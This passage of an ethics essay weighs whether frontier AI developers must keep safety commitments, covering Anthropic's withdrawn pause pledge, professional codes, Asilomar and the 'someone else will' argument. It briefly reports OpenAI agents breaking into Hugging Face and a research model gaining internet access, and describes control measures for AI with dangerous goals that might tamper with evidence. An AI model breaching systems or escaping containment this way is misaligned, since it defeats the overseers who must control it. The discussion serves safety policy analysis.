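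*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts twelve companies with a framework by early 2026, so at least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had none. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues marked twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries and gave them between 8% and 35%. Those criteria ask for more than the companies had promised, so the low marks show weak frameworks rather than breaches. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro about a month before publishing a full account of its safety tests. The company said it was honouring the commitments.

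### The commitment that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's policy was stricter than either agreement. Anthropic (2023) committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet follow the safety procedures they required. It added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, the company called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

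Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It kept the existing safeguards but turned the more demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following unilaterally. The company's reason was that careful developers might fall behind careless ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

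Several people who follow Anthropic closely said it had broken its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate took place, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, so that it could not back out later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the commitments, and that abandoning them would make later agreements between companies harder. Others said people had chosen jobs because of the pause commitment. Williams and Freund, who came round to a fairly positive view of the new version, also thought Anthropic had given the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

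Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0, replied that revision had always been part of the plan and that he had expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He also denied that the company could revise it whenever it liked, since this change took a year after he began pushing for it in February 2025. But he wished the original had given less of an impression of unilateral commitment.

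Karnofsky is right that Anthropic reserved the power to revise its policy. The 2023 text says that the policy will probably change and requires the board to approve updates. It also says that Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new safety level or adjusting the tests. It allows a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. This exception would have been unnecessary if ordinary competition were already a good enough reason to loosen the policy.

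Anthropic could easily have reserved more room to depart from its policy. When the evaluator METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, it suggested a clause allowing a company to carry on if less careful rivals were rushing ahead. Anthropic's first version included only the much narrower emergency exception. According to Williams and Freund, the second version added a broader clause in a footnote, which let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. That supports Karnofsky's case as far as the later versions are concerned. Yet when Anthropic explained version 3.0, it wrote that the previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

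| Condition | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Anthropic's policy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To whom | The US government | The British and South Korean governments | The public at large |
| Accepted | Yes, the government asked for it | Yes, the governments announced it | By those who acted on it or sought assurances |
| Right to change | None stated, but it ends when similar regulation arrives | Companies choose their own thresholds | Update process, with major loosening only in an emergency |

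On the assurance account, the case against Anthropic is weakest on the question of who received the promise. "The public" never asked for the pause commitment and can't meet to waive it. But Habryka comes close to satisfying Scanlon's conditions, because he wanted to know whether the company would stop, and its staff knew this and told him it would. It is doubtful that employees can promise on a company's behalf in conversation, but Anthropic clearly could make a promise by publishing its policy, and in doing so it invited people to expect the same thing. If it was a promise, Anthropic needed either the consent of the people it was made to or a special justification for breaking it. Competition is a weak justification, because everybody could see it coming in 2023. A better one is the claim that keeping the promise would now make the world more dangerous, which depends on how rivals would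 respond to a pause.

Anthropic's policy change is easier to defend on the reliance account, because the company announced it before it had to choose between pausing and proceeding, which gave people time to adjust. Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had made important plans because of the policy, which is the right thing to ask about on this account. A researcher who turned down another job because of the pause commitment has lost something, and might reasonably ask to leave on good terms without giving up shares. People who argued against stricter laws because they trusted the policy also have a grievance, but no obvious remedy.

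Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said that he would feel betrayed if he had ever given the policy the slightest credence. He has little claim under either account, since he took no assurance from the policy and didn't rely on it. This seems uncomfortable, because it means that a company owes least to the people who trust it least.

Anthropic probably did break a promise, though it behaved better than a company that leaves a commitment on its website and ignores it when it applies. Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic but thanked it for the warning. Williams and Freund think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow, but they fear that other companies will weaken their policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

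Withdrawing the policy doesn't cancel the company's other promises. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, which include not deploying a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds. On a plain reading, it still owes that to the governments that accepted the commitments. Withdrawing the policy also doesn't end a duty that rests on danger to other people. If the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster is a good reason to do the review, it was one before the developer promised anything and remains one after it withdraws the promise.

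### Engineers and their codes

People can take on duties by joining a profession as well as by making promises. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States tells its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". It also requires engineers to tell their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if their judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery treats the public good as the primary consideration.

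The philosopher Michael Davis used the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster to explain why such a code might bind people. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather. A senior manager told the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then approved the launch, and seven astronauts died. Davis argued that a code is an agreement among engineers that protects each of them from this kind of pressure, because an engineer can refuse more easily if any replacement would also refuse. Anyone who claims the title of engineer gets that protection, and in fairness owes it to the other engineers to follow the code too.

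The argument applies only partly to AI researchers. Most have no licence that a professional body could revoke. Few have accepted a professional code, and a code gives little protection to those who refuse work, since a company can usually find somebody else willing to train the next model. On Davis's account, they therefore have a weaker professional duty than a bridge engineer, even if their work is more dangerous. They still have reason to create a code, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter was arguably a start. Employees of competing companies signed it together, so nobody had to take a position alone.

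### Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes postponed research that might be dangerous when no code or law required it. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into bacteria that can live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected. By 1974 new methods had made it easy for many laboratories to join DNA from different species. That July, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including ones that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines.

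As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, for instance by using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would still be deferred. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

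The research turned out to be much safer than many had feared, and the NIH later relaxed the rules. The scientists couldn't have known this in 1974, so it doesn't show that the moratorium was a mistake. The episode shows that a profession can stop dangerous work for months before any regulation exists, and that its own proposals can become official rules. It doesn't settle whether the scientists had a duty to stop. If they did, it was presumably because they understood the danger before anyone else and could avoid it with only a modest sacrifice.

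The cost of waiting is one reason to doubt the parallel with AI companies. A biologist who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but wouldn't lose $3 billion or have to answer to shareholders. Most of the biologists also depended on a few public funders, who could stop paying anyone who broke the rules, whereas a frontier developer gets its money from investors who want the model released. Berg wrote in 2008 that most of the scientists in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely, while many now worked for companies that put commercial considerations first.

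Companies have the advantage that five developers could meet in a small room. But the scientists at Asilomar were deciding about their own experiments, while a company's researcher can't promise that the company will stop, so its executives would have to attend too.

### Whether staff should leave

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and said he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with rivals. He objected to the race itself, calling it a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" in a post quoted in Financial Express' *'I resigned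 from Anthropic'* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that two senior colleagues publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

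A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He also grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. The essay is partly a recruiting pitch, since Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and tells readers that it lacks people like them. His interest in recruiting doesn't make the argument wrong, and staff with valuable shares have a larger interest in rejecting it.

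The most common argument for staying is that somebody less careful would take the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, it will go to somebody who would do the research with more zeal. If only consequences count, George should take the job. Williams thought it mattered that George himself would be making the weapons. The argument for staying also excuses too much, because everyone in a race can use it at once, and Marks's account suggests that whole companies do.

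The argument for staying at a frontier lab is more convincing from people whose work makes models safer. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that nobody should work at one, because its main output is research that speeds up AI. That may be true of the company without settling what one employee should do. If a safety researcher leaves, the company keeps training models and tests them less well. A researcher in Coxon's old job, whose work makes models more capable, has a weaker argument for staying.

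Staff can also change what their company promises. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, recalls in *Principles for the AGI Race* that an early draft of the company's safety framework didn't commit it to holding back systems it had rated a critical danger. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI added the commitment. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such pressure works partly because companies fear losing talented people who decide they are working for the bad guys. That fear depends on some people leaving, and Saunders says many or all of those who objected at OpenAI later did.

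Saunders resigned too. He thinks leaving is the safest default for people whose employer withholds information from them, ignores bad decisions or is accountable to nobody. His model is Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get an atomic bomb. The test is useful because employees can apply it using what they observe, without guessing how the race will end. Joe Benton took a middle course when he left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he says he will join METR, where he will still use his skills to check the companies' models.

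In the review case, an engineer who ran the tests can report the danger to the board and can refuse to sign a safety summary that leaves it out. If the company publishes the summary anyway, staying on and saying nothing seems hard to justify. Resigning without explaining why would ease the engineer's conscience but would not protect anyone from the danger.

### Those who promised least

The hypothetical developer has signed no commitments, so if promises were the only ground of duty, it could release its model at once, while a rival that had published a strict policy would have to wait. Duties would be weakest for the companies that worry people most. Every company would also have a reason to promise less, particularly if critics are angrier with those who break commitments than with those who never made any. Professional codes have the same gap, because they bind engineers who accept them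 but have little bearing on an executive or investor who doesn't.

A promise is most useful for settling details that other grounds of duty leave open, such as how long a review should last and who should do it. If a company publicly promises a six-month review by a particular reviewer, the people it assured can hold it to those terms.

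## Whether the duty holds when competitors ignore it

A promise can bind one company on its own, but several of the other accounts describe a rule for everybody. Hooker chose the code that would work best if about 90% of people accepted it, and an ideal regulator would make all five developers in the review case wait for their reviews. If they all waited, none would lose its place to another. But the other four won't wait, and the best rule for a group isn't always the best way for one member to act when the others ignore it.

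### Following a rule that others break

This is a version of the problem of the second best, which Steinberg used against Heath. Following a good rule can do harm when others break it, just as breaking up the cement monopoly could leave people worse off. If everyone else on a motorway drives at 80 miles an hour, one car that keeps to the limit of 60 may cause more crashes than it prevents.

In theory, rivals' neglect of a duty can be a reason for more caution as well as for less, though companies that cite their rivals usually treat it as a reason for less. Suppose five boats fish a lake that can spare 100 tons a year, so a fair rule allows each boat 20. If four boats take 24 tons each, only 4 tons remain, and the fifth boat will damage the stock unless it takes far less than its 20. Similarly, if the public can tolerate only so much danger from AI in total, four unreviewed releases give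 the fifth developer more reason to be careful.

The philosopher Liam Murphy thought it unfair to ask people who comply with a duty to make up for those who don't. His *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) treats the duty to help people in need as a joint project in which each person has to sacrifice only as much as they would if everyone did their part. Other people's failures therefore neither raise nor cancel anyone's fair share. Someone who would owe a tenth of their income if everybody gave still owes a tenth when hardly anyone does. Likewise, a developer can't use Murphy's principle to argue that it owes nothing because its rivals do nothing.

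The developer could use Murphy's principle to argue that it owes less. Suppose the delay would cost its owners only $1 billion if all five developers waited, but costs them $3 billion because rivals keep selling in the meantime. The principle seems to excuse the developer from paying the other $2 billion, which results from the rivals' failure to wait.

But Murphy was writing about helping people, and even there the limit can look too lenient. If two strangers could each save one of two drowning children and one stranger walks away, the limit seems to let the other go home after saving one child. The limit is even less plausible for a company that creates the danger. A driver's duty to slow down near a school isn't a share of a joint project, and it doesn't shrink when everyone else speeds, even if their speeding makes it more awkward to slow down.

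### "Everyone's doing it"

Ronald Green, a business ethicist, asked in a 1991 article when "everyone's doing it" morally justifies an action. He proposed five conditions, which roughly limit this justification to cases where refusing to join in would place a heavy burden on somebody and do little to reduce the harm.

Suppose every developer publishes test scores from the most flattering settings, and customers know this and discount all the scores. A developer that published scores from ordinary settings would look worse than it is, and hardly anyone would be better informed. The excuse that competitors ignore the duty seems reasonable there. It fails for the review, which costs the company little and makes its own model much safer, whatever rivals do with theirs.

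In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* (2019), Robert Hughes asks whether a business must obey a burdensome law that its competitors break. An example would be a haulage firm whose rivals keep drivers at the wheel for longer than the law allows. Hughes finds that many theories of the duty to obey the law give no clear answer, but argues that a broadly Kantian theory can explain why businesses should obey at least some laws under this kind of pressure.

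That conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a frontier developer, because it depends on the authority of a law, and no law governs the developer yet. The reason for limiting driving hours carries over, since tired drivers kill people whether or not a law limits their hours. The haulage firm can also report its rivals to the police, which the developer can't do. That makes the developer's position harder, but it is mainly a reason to pass a law.

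### "If I don't, someone else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover treated this argument more sympathetically than most in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A refusal like that of Williams's chemist George may change nothing, and people who judge acts by their results have to take that seriously. But Glover replied that refusals have side effects that are easy to overlook, such as their influence on other people.

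Glover also showed how badly the argument can go wrong when many people use it. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bowl. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can feel the loss of one bean, so every bandit can say that he made no difference, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, even if nobody could perceive that fraction. In the review case, adding a one in a million risk to each person is like taking one bean from each bowl, and five unreviewed releases take five.

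The "someone else will" argument also requires one act to replace another. If George refuses the job, his replacement does the same work, so it gets done once either way. But the four rivals would release their models whether or not the developer delayed its own, so its release would add a fifth danger to theirs. The argument is relevant only to dangers that a rival would create because the developer held back.

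### Anthropic's collective action argument

Anthropic makes this narrower claim in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the most detailed account any frontier developer has given of the problem. The policy, which took effect in July, keeps the reasoning Anthropic introduced in February, when it dropped its pause commitment and, in some critics' view, broke a promise. Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research or advance the public benefit.

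Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore loosened its commitments in response to an expected danger, before any rival had forced it to choose.

The policy lists dangerous abilities that a model might acquire. For each, one column describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and another gives its recommendations for the whole industry.

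The most important entry concerns AI that automates research, including AI research. A developer reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects two years' normal progress in one year, plausibly because of automation, and the pace seems likely to increase further. If extra computing power and better methods together increase effective scale ninefold in a normal year, doubling the rate of progress would bring an 81-fold increase.

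| Danger once AI automates research | What Anthropic plans whatever others do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse or steal the model | Fund ambitious security research, and get its own testers to beat its bug-bounty participants at finding ways round the safeguards | A strong argument that no user or team, even with a leading state's backing, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This probably needs the second highest of the five security levels defined by the think tank RAND |
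| Insiders misuse the model | Log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff and from AI systems | A strong argument that even malicious staff with full access gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Controls would have to cover the chief executive |
| The model has dangerous goals | Assess its behaviour systematically, partly by examining its internal workings | A strong argument that it has no such goals or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe, allowing for the chance that AI systems tampered with the evidence |

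Anthropic also plans to publish its progress on these measures in risk reports, with at least one outside expert reviewing them.

The columns differ in kind as well as in difficulty. Anthropic's plan mostly lists actions, while the industry column describes a result, a convincing case that catastrophe is unlikely. A company could carry out the whole plan and still have a model that fails the industry standard. In the review case, this is like promising to run every available test without promising to hold back the model if the results are bad.

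### Commitments that depend on rivals

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic promises to hold back if it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of safety, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to copy it, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

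These commitments don't apply when a rival is close behind and careless, which is when people most fear a race. They also don't apply when nobody knows how careful the rival is, because the promises to delay require clear or strong evidence. The developer in the review case has four rivals that refuse to do reviews. Unless it had a clear lead over them, Appendix A wouldn't require it to wait.

Conditional promises can still be useful. If all five developers promised to match careful competitors, and each could see that the others were careful, none would have a reason to defect. But all five could also release at once without breaking that promise, because each could say that the others hadn't yet shown that they were safe, so somebody has to go first. Anthropic expects to do part of this by setting an example, and since April it has stated in its policy that it would "strongly consider"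 pausing even where Appendix A doesn't apply.

The appendix may soon matter. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the automated research threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told the American securities regulator it had met that threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met it. If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, its own policy makes its duty to delay depend on how far behind its rivals are. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind.

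### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve

The other leading developers have kept similar freedoms in fewer words. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's argument because it applies only after a competitor has released such a system.

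Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 states that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field adopts them. The company therefore presents them as recommendations to the industry, and its own adoption may depend on what others do. This reasoning is sound for some precautions. If one company spends heavily to guard its model against foreign spies while a rival leaves an equally capable model poorly guarded, the spies can steal the rival's. The reasoning is much weaker for a company's review of its own model, which makes that model safer whatever competitors do.

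In August 2026, while pausing some of OpenAI's training, Sam Altman wrote that the entire field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Taken at face value, this position is closer to Anthropic's old policy than to its new one.

### When restraint makes things worse

Some figures can illustrate the collective action argument. Suppose that releasing now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and that the six-month delay would cut this to 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the delay has probability q of giving the lead to a less careful rival, whose lead would add a 1 in 500 chance of the same disaster. The total risk from waiting is then 1 in 10,000 plus q/500. The two risks are equal when q is 0.45, so waiting is worse only if it is more than 45% likely to hand over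 the lead.

| Chance that the delay puts the careless rival in the lead | Expected deaths if the developer releases now | Expected deaths if it waits for the review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,000 | 800 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 2,400 |
| 25% | 8,000 | 4,800 |
| 45% | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 70% | 8,000 | 12,000 |

The argument is therefore valid, and someone who cares about results can't dismiss it. But it makes the strong assumption that a rival in the lead adds twice as much danger as the developer's own unreviewed model. If the added danger were only 1 in 2,000, waiting would be better even if the rival were certain to take the lead. If it were 1 in 200, the break-even value of q would fall to 0.18.

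The relevant probability is also the increase in the rival's chance of taking the lead that the delay causes. If that chance is 30% when the developer releases at once and 60% when it waits, then q is 0.3 and the developer should wait. A company that worries about the full 60% may be counting risk that it would face even if it released at once.

The developer could also choose a review shorter than six months. Suppose a two-month review would reduce the risk by 6 in 10,000 instead of 9 in 10,000. Its break-even point is 0.3, but the rival has only a third as much time to catch up.

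A developer that holds back can also lead its rivals to do the same. If their models are as dangerous as its own, each rival that follows by doing a review saves another 7,200 expected lives. If the developer can expect one rival to follow, the break-even value of q rises to 0.9. If it can expect two, no value of q is high enough to justify releasing now.

### Who estimates the probability

In practice the developer supplies every number in this calculation and stands to gain $3 billion if q comes out above 0.45. If the developer releases early, nobody can check q afterwards, because nobody will learn whether the rival would have overtaken it.

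A modest error can change the decision. If the true value of q is 0.3 and the developer's executives sincerely believe it is 0.5, they will release the model and cause 2,400 more expected deaths than if they had waited. Competition also gives every company a reason to rate its rivals as less careful than itself, though at most one developer can be more careful than all the others. If all five trusted their own judgement of their rivals, all five would release.

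Real estimates of this kind can fall so close to a threshold that honest assessors disagree about whether it has been crossed. In an August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration in its progress at less than a factor of 2, the level at which its threshold applies. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that the models hadn't.

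Anthropic's policy partly addresses the problem. If the company relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose the danger when it decides to go ahead, it must report what it knows about its competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, must then explicitly approve the report. These are useful checks on executives, but the directors also have a duty to a company that wants to keep its lead.

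Rivalry also makes outside checking harder. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR's wider study found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but defended them partly because the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but it means that fear of rivals can give a company reason both to move quickly and to withhold the evidence others need to judge whether its speed is justified.

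### OpenAI's pauses and what rivals did

OpenAI held back several times in 2026, and its experience gives some evidence of what happens to developers that show restraint. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there were signs that its next model might cross OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. According to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), the new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power.

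For a few weeks, others seemed to be slowing too. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers may not overtake, although no company had formally agreed to slow down. Anthropic had also briefly paused work on new systems after similar incidents in its own tests. This looks like restraint spreading, but both companies had just had alarming incidents of their own, which would explain the pauses equally well.

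At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, so it may have had less to lose than usual by slowing down. On 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

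OpenAI had paused training but continued to compete for sales throughout, and its rivals had paused neither training nor sales. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and about 90 minutes later OpenAI launched two cheaper versions of its leading model at half the previous generation's prices. The two companies released eight models in 29 days, according to Exame's *Me acorde quando setembro acabar* (2026).

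The clearest sacrifice came on 28 September, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, and a smaller model followed on 7 October (International Business Times, *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*). Google did show some caution by limiting the first release of Gemini 4 Argon to people who defend computer systems (AI Central, 2026, *The AI Landscape*), though probably because of what Argon could do and not because of OpenAI's example.

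There is also little sign that waiting did OpenAI much harm. 梁 (2026) reports in *你放假，AI在进化*, a Chinese account of that week, that a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly matched the delayed one on coding and computer use, and that some bank analysts thought the delay commercially sensible. SoftBank paid OpenAI a further $10 billion on 1 October, but it had presumably agreed to the instalment earlier. OpenAI's investors were unhappy in August, but their complaint was about revenue growth in the months before the pause, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

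The same article puts OpenAI's revenue for April to June at $6.7 billion and Anthropic's at over $11.5 billion. Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei later said this had probably lost it a significant part of its lead. A company can evidently withhold its best model for four months and still outsell its main rival, though Anthropic had other good products to sell and might have earned more by releasing Mythos.

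Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning in late November when its latest training delay became news, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. It also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or the new one. That weakens all this evidence, because a pause can't reassure rivals who can't verify it. Some readers of OpenAI's August announcement wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a cover story for training runs that had gone badly.

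Amodei describes one way good practice could spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up everyone else. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that by Amodei's own account it could do some of the good from second place.

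None of these episodes is a good test of the six-month review. An eleven-day pause in training was very unlikely to give a competitor the lead, so its value of q was close to zero. The 2026 record does make it harder to believe the bleakest version of the argument, in which any developer that slows down alone will be ruined, but it gives little reason to expect rivals to follow promptly.

### Which duties depend on what rivals do

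On the view that a company owes only legal compliance, the developer never had a duty to do the review, so rivals' conduct makes no difference. On the other accounts, the duty mostly still holds when competitors ignore it, with exceptions that differ from one account to another.

An ideal regulator writing a rule for one willing company would weigh the danger from a careless rival against the rule's benefits. If q is 0.1, the review prevents 5,600 expected deaths instead of 7,200. At an assumed value of $10 million per life, that is worth $56 billion, so the review is still well worth doing. Hooker's rule about preventing disasters could require the developer to release early if waiting were clearly much more dangerous, but not if the two risks were close.

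Scanlon would ask which principles the people at risk could reject. Few of them would accept a principle that lets each company excuse itself by pointing to the others, since it would remove everyone's protection at once. But if q really were 0.7, each person would face a risk of 1 in a million from an early release and 1.5 in a million from waiting. An ex ante contractualist should then permit the early release, provided that no safer option, such as a shorter review, was available.

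On a strict rights view, it may be wrong for a developer to endanger people even if they would be safer overall as a result. Nozick denied that people may violate some rights in order to reduce the total number of violations. If a rival does something reckless, the rival wrongs its victims, and the developer isn't entitled to endanger them first. This is hard to accept when the same 8 billion people are in danger either way and would be safer if the developer went ahead. It seems more reasonable to require very good evidence that they would be safer, preferably evidence that somebody else has checked.

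Other duties depend on what competitors do. A promise conditional on competitors' conduct, like those in Anthropic's Appendix A, binds only when its condition is met. Limiting the speed of AI development does little good if only one company of five does it, and guarding secrets does little good if a rival leaves the same secrets unprotected. As with the rule about which side of the road to drive on, the developer's duty in these cases is to help establish a common rule and to follow it once enough others do. The duty to support legislation grows stronger when rivals are careless, because voluntary restraint works least well then.

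The duty not to deceive the public doesn't depend on what rivals do. A developer that hides its 1 in 1,000 result misleads the people it endangers, even if other companies do the same, and a false safety summary doesn't make any rival more careful. Withholding technical details that would speed up competitors is different, because it needn't leave anyone with a false belief about the danger.

An honest developer may lose customers to a company that says nothing. But a developer that relies on the collective action argument has a special reason to be open, since it is asking the public to accept a danger for the public's own good. Anthropic's policy requires part of this openness. It commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of rivals' models. Legislators who learn that a company considers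 its own model dangerous and its competitors' models worse have grounds to investigate them all.

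## Who decides what the duty requires when no authority has

Suppose all five developers in the review case agree that they must be reasonably safe. One thinks this requires a six-month outside review, another thinks it requires two weeks of tests by its own staff, and a third thinks its model is already safe enough. No authority exists to tell them what the duty requires. A sceptic may wonder whether a duty that allows such different readings requires anything.

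### How authority completes a principle

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gave a partial answer in the *Summa Theologiae*. He held that lawmakers derive laws from natural law, the moral principles people can work out by reason, in two ways. Some laws are conclusions from those principles, as when people conclude that murder is wrong because they should harm nobody. Others are what he called determinations, which settle details that the principles leave open. People can see by reason that a thief deserves some punishment, but not whether it should be a fine or prison, so somebody has to choose. Aquinas compared this to a craftsman who knows in general what a house is but still has to give a particular house its shape. A conclusion binds people whether or not anyone enacts it, while a determination has only the force that human law gives it.

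The legal philosopher John Finnis brought the idea into modern legal theory in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). His version of the craftsman is an architect designing a maternity hospital. The commission rules out doorways too small for a patient to get through but leaves many sensible sizes. Finnis thought that a group which needs one answer can get it only by agreeing unanimously or by giving somebody the authority to choose.

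The rule about which side to drive on shows why somebody has to choose even when the options are equally good. A driver who keeps left does nothing wrong until a legislature picks the right-hand side, and then endangers everyone on the road. But even without a rule, a driver who sees a car coming head-on has to slow down.

It matters much more who chooses the safety standards for frontier models than who chooses which side of the road people drive on. Road users hardly care which side they drive on, and they all create and bear much the same risk, so a custom would serve nearly as well as a law. A lenient standard for frontier models saves the developer money and leaves other people with the danger.

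### Duties that are incomplete without law

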